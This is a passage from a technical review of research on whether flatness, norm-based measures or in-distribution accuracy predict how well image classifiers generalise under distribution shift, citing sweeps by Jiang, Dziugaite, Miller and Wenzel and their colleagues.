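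Larger cells usually make d_K smaller but r larger. Smaller cells have the opposite effect and increase K. In one synthetic experiment, Zou and colleagues use K = 1,000 and n = 500, which makes the last term about five times M. The bound therefore does not usefully limit the error there, although it is tighter than an older bound that grows with the size of the model.

They also give the example of ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. A stronger penalty gives a flatter solution by their measure. In their simulation, the true coefficients rotate away from the training ones (a concept shift), and models with a stronger penalty have a lower OOD loss.

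With unlimited noise-free training data and independent features of variance 1, one can work out the errors by hand. A penalty of 1 halves both the fitted coefficients and κ. If the true coefficients have length 1, the squared errors are:

| Rotation of the true coefficients | No penalty (sharper) | Penalty of 1 (flatter) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30° | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 90° | 2.00 | 1.25 |
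| 180° | 4.00 | 2.25 |

The flatter model's error always rises half as much as the sharper model's, so flatness correctly predicts which model has the smaller gap between shifted and original error. But the flatter model has the lower error only for rotations above about 41°, so which model is better depends on the size of the shift, even in an example chosen to show the benefit of flatness.

On real images, Zou and colleagues found that sharper networks tended to have lower OOD accuracy. One test used 18 networks trained on tissue slides from several hospitals, and another used 60 networks for each of four visual styles, such as photos and sketches. The researchers plotted sharpness against OOD accuracy without accounting for ID accuracy, so the flatter networks may simply have been more accurate on both ID and OOD data.

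*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) derives another bound that includes sharpness, for a sequence of shifted distributions. It too has terms other than sharpness, including one for how far the best weights move from one distribution to the next.

### Models that are equal on ID data

Trained models differ under a shift in ways that their ID performance doesn't reveal. A loose bound alone wouldn't show this, since it may be loose only because the proof is crude. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out ID data.

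A standard epidemic model shows how parameters that fit the same early data can give different predictions later. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days people stay infectious. The rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs therefore fit early case counts equally well, but the first predicts that 23% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 40%. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, some forecasts that fitted the early data equally well had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

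They then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, with different seeds and starting values for the fine-tuning. The test sets were ImageNet, four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets:

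| Test set | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks varies more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. In-distribution accuracy can't explain this, because it is almost the same for all of them. The spread is much smaller for brightness and ObjectNet, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the shift.

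D'Amour and colleagues also found only weak correlations between accuracy on one corruption and accuracy on another, none of them clearly different from zero. If accuracies on several shifts are uncorrelated, the R-squared values of any single property with each of them add up to at most 1. With four such shifts, the property's average R-squared is at most 0.25. This limit applies even to properties nobody has thought of yet.

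That limit is exact only if the true correlations are zero, and 50 networks are too few to rule out correlations of about 0.2. It also applies only among nearly identical networks. Across networks that range from poor to excellent, accuracy may rise on all the corruptions together.

Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues used data from British patients to build 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure. Genetic variants often come in groups that are nearly interchangeable in the training population, and each predictor used a different selection from these groups. The predictors did about equally well on other British patients, but their performance varied far more on non-British ones. The Spearman rank correlation between performance on British and non-British patients was only 0.135, on a scale from −1 to 1.

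They also show in theory that one can choose a shift to hurt a particular model. The networks they analyse have a random, fixed first layer, and different random draws give almost the same ID error. For any one network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but barely affects an independently drawn network. The choice of shift can therefore determine which of two such networks has the higher error. These shifts are adversarial, though, and blur or a new camera would rarely hurt one network so selectively.

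### No single constraint suits every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no fixed rule for making a network ignore an attribute works for every shift. Many training methods use such a rule to try to get around underspecification. They penalise a network if its internal features carry information about an attribute that is likely to change, such as a digit's colour, which has nothing to do with which digit it is.

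They assume that some features of the input cause the label, such as a digit's shape, and that these keep the same relation to the label everywhere. A good network should rely on them. An independence constraint is valid if the causal features themselves satisfy it. Otherwise, enforcing it makes the network discard information that it needs. Two common constraints require the network's features to be independent of the attribute, either across all the data or among examples with the same label. Their validity depends on how the attribute and the label are related:

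| Relation between attribute and label | Independence across all data | Independence within each label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | valid | valid |
| The label causes the attribute | not valid | valid |
| A hidden factor affects both | valid | not valid |
| Both affect which examples enter the dataset | not valid | valid |

Suppose someone colours most of the high digits red and most of the low ones green. Shape and colour are then correlated across the whole dataset, because both are correlated with the label. A network whose features must be independent of colour therefore has to discard much of its information about shape. Among the high digits alone, shape doesn't predict colour, and the same is true of the low digits, so the network can keep that information if its features only have to be independent of colour within each label.

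It does cause harm if there is a hidden factor. For example, doctors might diagnose an illness from a scan and the patient's history, and the history might also determine which scanner they use. Even if the scan's appearance is unrelated to the scanner across all patients, it predicts the scanner among diagnosed patients, because those diagnosed despite a normal-looking scan mostly have a worrying history.

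Neither constraint in the table is valid in all four rows, and Kaur and colleagues prove that no other independence constraint on these variables is. The result holds even if only one attribute shifts. If the causal features also differ between the places the data come from, both constraints fail unless applied to each place separately.

The theorem is about training methods, but it matters for measures too. Suppose someone scores networks by how little their features reveal about colour. A good score is a good sign when colour is unrelated to the label, but a bad sign when the label determines the colour, because the network may then have lost information about shape.

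Kaur and colleagues chose the constraint to match the known relation between the label and the digits' colour or angle. On digits whose colour depended on the label, their method reached 70.4% accuracy in an unseen setting, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training and 50.0% for the best other method. Their method had the advantage of using colour labels, which the standard versions of the other methods did not use. On rotated digits, where the angle was unrelated to the label, nearly every method scored between 61% and 63%.

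A comparison on photographs of toys is cleaner because only the constraint changes. In these photographs, the lighting depended on the type of toy. Training with the right constraint gave 85.4% accuracy, compared with 72.7% to 79.7% for three wrong constraints and 65.5% for ordinary training. But strengthening the penalty for a wrong constraint could push accuracy below 40%. A wrong constraint can therefore still help if its penalty is weak.

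More training data from the same source wouldn't reveal which constraint is right in general. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out that cause and effect are not properties of the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so even infinitely many ID examples may not be enough. Identifying the right constraint requires knowing how the data were generated or having data from several settings.

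### Shifts that are alike

These arguments rule out a single predictor that works for every conceivable shift, but one could still work for the shifts people actually meet. In the two-feature example, A beats B only if the first feature's variance is more than 1.6 times the second's. If every shift in practice stayed below that ratio, B would always be better and ID error would always rank the two correctly. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) argues that no method can work on all shifts without assumptions, but that real shifts may share a simple structure that makes OOD accuracy predictable.

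Some shifts also affect most models in much the same way. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives the example of a test set with fewer ambiguous images, which is easier for nearly every model. In contrast, moving a written character sideways raises the error of fully connected networks but hardly affects convolutional ones, which apply the same filters across the whole image.

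For ordinary linear regression, one can sometimes tell how hard a shift is without looking at a model. With independent features, the expected excess error is proportional to the average of (test variance / training variance) over the features. If the training variances are 4 and 1, this average is 1 without a shift. It rises to 2.125 if the test variances are 1 and 4, and falls to about 0.81 if they are 4.5 and 0.5. The second shift reduces the error because it puts more weight on the first feature, which the model learned better.

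In *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) work out when ranking models by ID error also ranks them correctly under a covariate shift. Their results may help to explain the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. In their simplest case, the models differ only in the strength of a ridge penalty, which shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion. If the true coefficients are (1, 1), one model's coefficients might have errors of (0.1, 0.1) and another's (0.2, 0.2). The second model has four times the excess error of the first, whatever the variances of the features. A and B could swap places only because they were wrong about different features.

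The result extends to noisy data and many features, and to models that differ in training loss or number of training examples. For squared error, it requires that the shift not systematically favour or avoid the directions in which the true coefficients are large, but this condition is unnecessary for the share of wrong labels. Scoring the same classifiers by logistic loss can break the order, so a predictor that works for one definition of error may fail for another.

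The theory also assumes that all the models use the same features, but different neural networks use different ones. LeJeune and colleagues trained several kinds of network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and tested them on a harder collection of digits. The theory fitted the results well for every kind except ResNet-50, but each kind followed its own curve. Two networks of different kinds can therefore have the same ID error and different errors on the harder digits.

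## Training sweeps that rank models on the original distribution

Theory has not settled whether flatness explains in-distribution (ID) generalisation, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite a training sweep by Jiang and colleagues for the ID half of their claim. In a sweep, researchers train many networks with systematically varied settings, compute a range of measures for each, and check which measures correctly rank the networks by how well they generalise.

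### The 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and used every combination, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks:

- batch size: 32, 64 or 128 images per update;
- dropout, which switches off units at random during training: 0%, 25% or 50%;
- learning rate: three values suited to each optimiser;
- depth: 2, 4 or 8 blocks of three layers;
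- width: 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer;
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights: none, or one of two strengths;
- optimiser: SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp.

Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01. Almost all the networks then had a training accuracy above 99%, so differences in the generalisation gap were almost entirely differences in test error. If training had stopped after a fixed number of steps, the networks that learned faster would have fitted their data more closely, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the gap. Even the small remaining differences in loss correlated with the gap (tau = 0.149).

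Networks trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) often couldn't reach the loss of 0.01 that the stopping rule required, so the sweep leaves out augmentation, although it is standard in practice.

The researchers ran the CIFAR-10 sweep five times and once on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This produced more than 10,000 networks, for which they computed over 40 measures.

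The most successful measure was a form of worst-case adaptive sharpness. It sets a limit on training error and finds how much the weights can change within that limit, rather than fixing the size of the change and measuring the error. Let α be the largest number for which the training error stays at or below 10% whenever each weight changes by at most α times its own size. The measure is 1/α². A network that can withstand changes of up to 10% has a sharpness of 100, and one that can withstand only 5% has a sharpness of 400.

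### The granulated score

Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this sweep, so a measure that ranks networks by depth, and orders those of equal depth at random, still gets a tau of 0.36.

Jiang and colleagues therefore also compare networks that differ in one setting only. For depth, they take three networks with depths of 2, 4 and 8 and the same values of everything else. If sharpness ranks two of the three pairs correctly, tau for this group is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. There are 3⁶ = 729 such groups for each hyperparameter. The granulated score Ψ averages over the groups and then over the hyperparameters:

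ψᵢ = average tau over the groups in which only hyperparameter i varies

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

The measure that only tracks depth has a Ψ of 0.11.

The table gives these scores for four measures. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path through the network, then adds up the results. The spectral bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The last column gives the score for a rule of thumb for each setting, such as "more dropout, smaller gap".

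| Setting varied | Worst-case adaptive sharpness | Same, without scaling to weight size | Path norm | Spectral bound | Rule of thumb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.532 | 0.252 | −0.262 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | −0.326 | 0.270 | −0.762 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.711 | 0.049 | −0.665 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.776 | 0.934 | −0.908 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.296 | 0.153 | −0.131 | −0.055 |
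| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.592 | 0.338 | −0.073 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.263 | 0.178 | −0.240 | 0.171 |
| **Ψ** | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.311 | −0.434 | |
| **Tau, whole sweep** | 0.484 | 0.399 | 0.373 | −0.537 | |

Adaptive sharpness has the highest tau and Ψ of all the measures. Its tau of 0.484 means it ranks about 74% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sharpness scaled to weight size does well for learning rate, depth and weight decay, but poorly for dropout. The rule of thumb gets the dropout order right almost every time, so the poor result isn't because dropout has little effect on the gap. Without the scaling, sharpness tends to get the order backwards. Dropout also increased several measures of weight size while shrinking the gap, the opposite of what theories based on small weights predict.

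The spectral bound is wrong more often than right for every setting. Its depth score is bad largely because the bound is a product over layers, which grows as layers are added. Replacing the product P of squared stretches over d layers with d·P^(1/d) changes the depth score from −0.909 to 0.909 and leaves the other six scores unchanged. Tau for the whole sweep rises from −0.559 to 0.102. Whether a measure looks promising can therefore depend on a choice of formula that has nothing to do with what the networks learned.

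### Comparison with a noisy oracle

To judge how good these scores are, Jiang and colleagues use an oracle that sees each network's true gap plus random noise.

| Predictor | Tau | Ψ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle, noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Oracle, noise of 5 percentage points | 0.438 | 0.256 |

Adaptive sharpness beats the 2-point oracle on Ψ but not on tau, where it is much closer to the 5-point oracle. Ψ compares networks that differ in only one setting. These often have similar generalisation gaps, so a little noise is enough to reverse the oracle's ranking of them. Tau compares pairs from the whole sweep, which tend to be further apart and so are easier for the oracle. They are no easier for sharpness, so its mistakes can't all be on near-ties.

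### The conditional independence test

Ψ still can't distinguish a measure that influences the gap from one that only changes along with it. Jiang and colleagues try to come closer to identifying causes with a test based on mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which has the higher value of the measure and V_g which has the larger gap. Let S be a set of hyperparameters whose values are known for both networks. The score is

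I(V_μ; V_g | S) / H(V_g | S)

where I is the mutual information given S and H is the uncertainty about V_g given S. It runs from 0 to 1. The researchers compute it for every S with at most two hyperparameters and keep the lowest value. If the lowest value is zero, the known hyperparameters account for the whole connection between the measure and the gap. This happens with the number of weights, which can tell us nothing more about the gap once we know depth and width.

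Adaptive sharpness scores 0.174 when S is empty and 0.054 at its lowest. At that lowest score, knowing which network is sharper removes about 5% of the uncertainty about which has the larger gap. The 5-point oracle scores 0.050 and the 2-point oracle scores 0.164.

The test has two serious weaknesses as evidence about causes. It ignores the direction of a relationship, so a measure can score well even if it consistently predicts the wrong direction. A version of the spectral bound that uses distances from the starting weights scores 0.056, slightly more than sharpness, although its tau is −0.576. The test also holds at most two of the seven hyperparameters fixed, so any of the others could still be changing both the measure and the gap.

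### Which flatness, and when training stops

The sweep includes several flatness measures, and they perform very differently. Average-case adaptive sharpness has a tau of 0.365, slightly below the path norm.

The full generalisation bounds often do worse than the sharpness term inside them. One bound, which combines worst-case adaptive sharpness with distance from the starting weights, has a tau of −0.225. It scores the same on depth and width as the number of weights does, which suggests that network size dominates the bound whenever the architecture changes. Distance from the starting weights alone has a tau of −0.263, so networks that had moved further tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. These results only partially support the PAC-Bayes argument for flatness, because the best predictor is one term of a bound and the theorem gives no guarantee for that term alone.

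The tau for adaptive sharpness varies little when the sweep is repeated, averaging 0.481 over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.003. On SVHN, its tau is 0.568 and its Ψ is 0.517. Its Ψ is still the highest of any measure, but several others have a higher tau, including the path norm divided by the margin (how far the score for the correct label exceeds the next highest).

The stopping point matters more. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training on CIFAR-10 at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the tau of adaptive sharpness fell to 0.361 and its Ψ to 0.256. The path norm then scored higher on both, at 0.389 and 0.345.

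### Average success and worst-case success

Dziugaite and colleagues ran a similar sweep but scored it differently. They varied learning rate, depth, width, the number of training images and the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). For each of the 1,000 combinations, they trained ten networks with different random seeds.

They then examined every change to a single setting, such as going from three blocks to four with everything else fixed. Ten networks before the change and ten after it make 100 pairs. The sign error for that change is the share of these pairs in which the measure and the gap move in opposite directions, so zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance level. There are 16,000 such changes, counting both directions, which gives 1.6 million pairs.

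Some pairs have gaps too similar for the test set to show which is larger. With 10,000 test images, the researchers ignore pairs whose gaps differ by less than about two percentage points, and they give more weight to larger differences. They also drop any change that leaves too few useful pairs. Of 4,000 changes in width, only 328 remain. Jiang and colleagues didn't filter out this noise, so the low scores for width in their sweep may be weak evidence about the measures.

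Each of the 24 measures has at least one change of setting for which its sign error is 1, meaning that it predicts the wrong direction for every pair that counts. The results vary by setting:

- Number of training images: most measures correctly predict that more data shrinks the gap. Some measures based on weight size can grow with more data, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
- Depth: many measures fail for most changes. Average-case adaptive sharpness does well from three blocks to four but fails completely from four to five. Almost all its failures are on CIFAR-10.
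- Width: every measure has a worst-case sign error close to 1, even after the noise filter.
- Learning rate: measures based on weight size do better than the others.

Dziugaite and colleagues judge a measure by its worst result because averaging would hide most of these failures. Ψ corresponds to an average sign error of (1 − Ψ)/2, so a Ψ of 0.516 is an average sign error of about 0.24. A measure with that average could be wrong about 24% of the time for every change of setting, or always right for 76% of the changes and always wrong for the rest.

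The worst-case standard is very hard to meet because a measure fails if it gets just one of thousands of changes wrong, and each new setting adds more chances to fail. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two networks, repeatedly, has good reason to care about the average instead. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope, and also report how each measure does on the easiest 90% of changes. On SVHN alone, some measures are fairly reliable by that standard.

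The study also tested whether a measure could predict the size of the generalisation gap, not just its direction. It fitted a straight line for each measure, chosen to minimise the worst-case error. Many measures beat a constant guess, and the path norm and some flatness measures were among the best. A measure can therefore be informative about generalisation and still fail the worst-case test on direction.

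The 24 measures don't include the worst-case adaptive sharpness that came first in the earlier sweep, as all their flatness measures use random changes to the weights. It would probably fail too if dropout were one of the settings. Its average tau for dropout is 0.148. Without ties, the tau for a group of three networks can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so an average that low means sharpness gets most pairs wrong in at least 14% of the groups. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because the rule of thumb for dropout is almost always right.

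### The prior probability of a function

Some researchers think that flatness is a rough stand-in for a better predictor. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, propose the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function before any training:

P(f) = probability that weights drawn from the starting distribution compute f

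Here a function is the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of images. Many different settings of the weights produce the same list, and P(f) measures how much of the space of weights they fill. Flatness describes only the area around one point in that space. A function that fills a large volume will usually be flat at most points, but it can have sharp spots. Rescaling the weights moves a network to another point without changing its function, so P(f) stays the same.

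There are two reasons to expect P(f) to predict test error. Earlier experiments found that SGD arrives at a function with a probability roughly proportional to P(f). Since trained networks usually generalise well, the functions with a high P(f) must mostly be good ones. There is also a simple bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m training examples has an error of at most

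(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 10% for a function with P(f) = e⁻⁵⁰⁰ and at most about 30% for one with P(f) = e⁻¹⁵⁰⁰.

These probabilities are far too small to estimate by drawing random weights, so Zhang and colleagues approximated them with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the network in the limit of infinite width. They used two small binary classification tasks. One was to separate low from high handwritten digits in MNIST, with 500 training images, and the other was to separate cars from cats in CIFAR-10, with 5,000. To get networks that generalise badly, they added wrongly labelled images to the training data. The networks still fitted the correctly labelled images perfectly, but their test error rose with the number of wrong labels.

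The logarithm of P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy in every experiment. Sharpness also correlated with test accuracy under ordinary SGD, but with much more scatter. For a small fully connected network, this second correlation broke down under Adam and under Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions. It weakened less for a ResNet-50 trained with Adam.

In another experiment, they kept training a network after it had fitted all its data. Sharpness kept falling even though the function no longer changed. When they rescaled the weights, sharpness rose sharply and P(f) initially stayed the same. The next few training steps moved the network away from its solution, but it soon returned to nearly the same function and its sharpness fell again. Rescaled networks may therefore be rare in ordinary training, which makes the rescaling objection less of a problem when comparing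 networks trained in the usual way.

But P(f) hasn't passed the kind of test that flatness has. Nearly all the variation in test error came from wrong labels, and Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels create an artificial set of models that can give misleading correlations. The sharpness measure that failed was also ordinary rather than adaptive sharpness. And P(f) depends on the labels the network gives to both the training and test images. It doesn't need the correct test labels, but it uses more information than a generalisation measure is normally allowed.

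### Measures that change when the error does not

A good measure should stay roughly the same when a change in training leaves the test error the same. Zhang and Louis test this by changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the length of training. Their example of the path norm falling from about 100,000 to near 0.1 after a change of optimiser is one of many:

- Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brings the path norm back up to between 100,000 and a million.
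- After a network has fitted all its training data, the path norm slowly falls under SGD but keeps rising under Adam.
- With more wrong labels in the training data, the path norm rises at one learning rate and falls at another.

A popular PAC-Bayes measure, which combines average-case sharpness with the size of the weights, is less sensitive to training settings. However, it has nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST (the pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, although the test errors differ greatly.

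Zhang and Louis's most rigorous test uses networks that compute the same function when all their weights are multiplied by a constant. They prove that training such a network with a fixed learning rate gives the same function at every step as training it with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay. Only the size of the weights differs. In their experiments, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed.

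They also give each measure an instability score. They take pairs of training runs whose test errors are within one percentage point of each other and calculate by what factor the measure typically differs. The table shows the median over six combinations of dataset and architecture:

| Measure | Typical factor between runs with similar test error |
| --- | --- |
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Average-case adaptive sharpness | 1.3 |
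| Average-case sharpness without scaling | 1.5 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10²⁸ |

Adaptive sharpness is one of the more stable measures here, though again only in its average-case form. A low score doesn't make a measure useful by itself. The number of weights is perfectly stable because training can't change it, but it ranked networks worse than chance in the sweep by Jiang and colleagues. The factors also don't account for how much each measure varies overall. A difference of 1.3 could be trivial for a measure that ranges over a factor of 1,000 but serious for one that ranges over a factor of 2.

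The optimiser affects generalisation, and Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond to it when the test error or the predictions also change. They object to measures that change a lot when neither does.

As an alternative, they recommend a bound based on the total P(f) of all functions that fit the training data. The bound rises as the dataset gets harder. For a fully connected network on MNIST, it stayed at 14% when they shuffled the pixels of all the images in the same way, which doesn't make the task harder for such a network. It rose to 53% when they shuffled the training and test images differently, and the test error rose to about 50%. But the bound depends only on the architecture and the training data, so it would give at most nine values to the 2,187 networks in the sweep, one for each combination of depth and width, and couldn't predict the effect of learning rate or dropout.

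### How strong the in-distribution half is

The evidence supports a narrow version of the in-distribution claim. Among small convolutional networks trained without augmentation to the same low loss, one form of adaptive sharpness ranks about three quarters of pairs correctly on two datasets. It is reasonable to call that measure a good single predictor on average, but the result is much weaker evidence for flatness in general, because other forms of flatness do noticeably worse and the best predictor changes if training stops earlier. These sweeps don't include transformers or shifted test sets.

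Fridovich-Keil and colleagues require a single explanation of out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness to be consistently the best. Flatness fails that standard on in-distribution (ID) data too. The path norm beats adaptive sharpness, a measure of flatness, for changes in depth and dropout, and for the whole CIFAR-10 sweep when training stops at a loss of 0.1. Dziugaite and colleagues judge measures by their worst case, and none of the 24 they tested explains ID generalisation by that standard.

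## Accuracy on the original test set as a predictor of robustness

In-distribution accuracy is the strongest candidate for a single predictor of out-of-distribution performance. It is easier to compute than sharpness or the path norm, because it needs only labelled test images. On many shifts it predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly, but on some it predicts very little, and on a few the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse.

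### The linear trend

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They fitted trend lines to the 78 models with ordinary ImageNet training, which range from AlexNet to much newer networks. The R-squared was 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. It was 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames, and the second set's categories don't match ImageNet's well.

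Miller and colleagues looked beyond ImageNet, with more than 3,000 models. Besides neural networks, they tested older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, which followed the same lines. The table shows some of their results:

| Shift | R-squared | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 to ImageNet pictures of the same classes (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
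| CIFAR-10 to foggy CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 to brightened CIFAR-10 | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photos to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photos to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

These fits use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a trend on the ordinary scale has to bend near the top, and the probit scale straightens it. Taori and colleagues use the similar logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p.

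Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training early or using as little as 1% of the training images only moved models along the line for CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set. The R-squared values are so high partly because the models vary widely in accuracy. A line through models with accuracies from 40% to 95% can fit very well even if it puts the best few in the wrong order. The 50 ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues had almost identical ID accuracy but differed by several points on pixelated images.

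### Why a line appears

The Ben-David bound only limits how high the shifted error can be, so it doesn't predict a line. Miller and colleagues therefore propose a simple model that produces one. It has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution centred on y·μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d directions. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x, where θ is a weight vector that we can scale to length 1. Its ID accuracy on the probit scale is θ·μ/σ.

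The shift changes the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation from σ to γσ. Then

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ)·probit(ID accuracy) + β·(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers but is tiny in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. With d = 100,000, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy gets about 92% on the shifted data, and one with 84.1% gets about 76%.

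This depends on Δ being unrelated to the classifiers. An adversary who knows their weights can choose a Δ that reduces the accuracy of some much more than others. Pretraining on other data may also give a model information about Δ and lift it above the line.

The line can also disappear if the features have different variances. Suppose one feature has class means of ±1 and a variance of 1, and another has means of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 84% accurate, and so is one that uses only the second. Now add noise with a variance of 1 to both features. The first classifier falls to 76% and the second to 54%. If the noise instead has a variance of 1 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second, matching the data, both fall to 76%.

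Miller and colleagues measured how well in-distribution (ID) accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicts accuracy on noisy images. The R-squared between the two was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also found that the trend breaks down for high-frequency corruptions, which mainly affect fine detail.

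The model doesn't account for every failure. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides, and the OOD slides come from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance level) to 95%. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but didn't remove it.

The relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, is nonlinear. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. ImageNet accuracy still helps predict how well the better models do on ImageNet-A, but a line fitted to the weaker models would have badly underestimated them.

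### 172 pairs of datasets

The largest comparison is by Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They took nine kinds of network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on new tasks, which produced over 31,000 models. From 36 datasets, they formed 172 pairs of an ID dataset and an OOD dataset with the same classes. The relation between the two accuracies took four forms:

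- a rising line, as in the earlier studies, but only for some pairs;
- a vertical line, where models with almost the same ID accuracy have very different OOD accuracies;
- a horizontal line, where ID accuracy varies but every model does badly on the OOD data;
- a cloud of points with no clear trend.

Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the networks on OOD data was largely random from one dataset pair to the next. This is evidence against the idea that the vertical lines appear because the ID task is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If that were the reason, the same networks should do best on every OOD dataset.

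They also tested other predictors that need only ID data, including calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), accuracy on adversarial images (ones altered slightly to fool the network) and accuracy on corrupted copies of the ID test set. ID accuracy had the highest average rank correlation with OOD accuracy. When they used regression to remove the part of OOD accuracy that ID accuracy predicts, the other measures explained little of what remained. Accuracy on corrupted images correlated strongly with OOD accuracy, but mostly because it also tracked ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues found a similar result for ImageNet. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24.

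Some predictors' correlations with OOD accuracy changed sign between tasks. Calibration had a strong positive correlation on wildlife photographs and a strong negative one on satellite images. Accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task was a better predictor than ID accuracy, but measuring it requires labelled data from at least one shift.

Averaging over the tasks hides most of these differences. The table shows the average errors of five of the nine architectures:

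| Architecture | ID error (%) | OOD error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT | 10.1 | 36.4 |
| Swin | 11.1 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4 | 40.6 |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.2 | 42.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.5 | 44.3 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the other four architectures also fit it. Someone choosing an architecture for an unknown task could therefore rely on ID error, although it might be useless for the particular shift they face. Similarly, adaptive sharpness was the best measure on average in one large sweep on ID data but failed for some changes of setting.

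### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues never found a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) did find negative correlations in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, and argue that earlier studies missed them because of how those studies chose their models.

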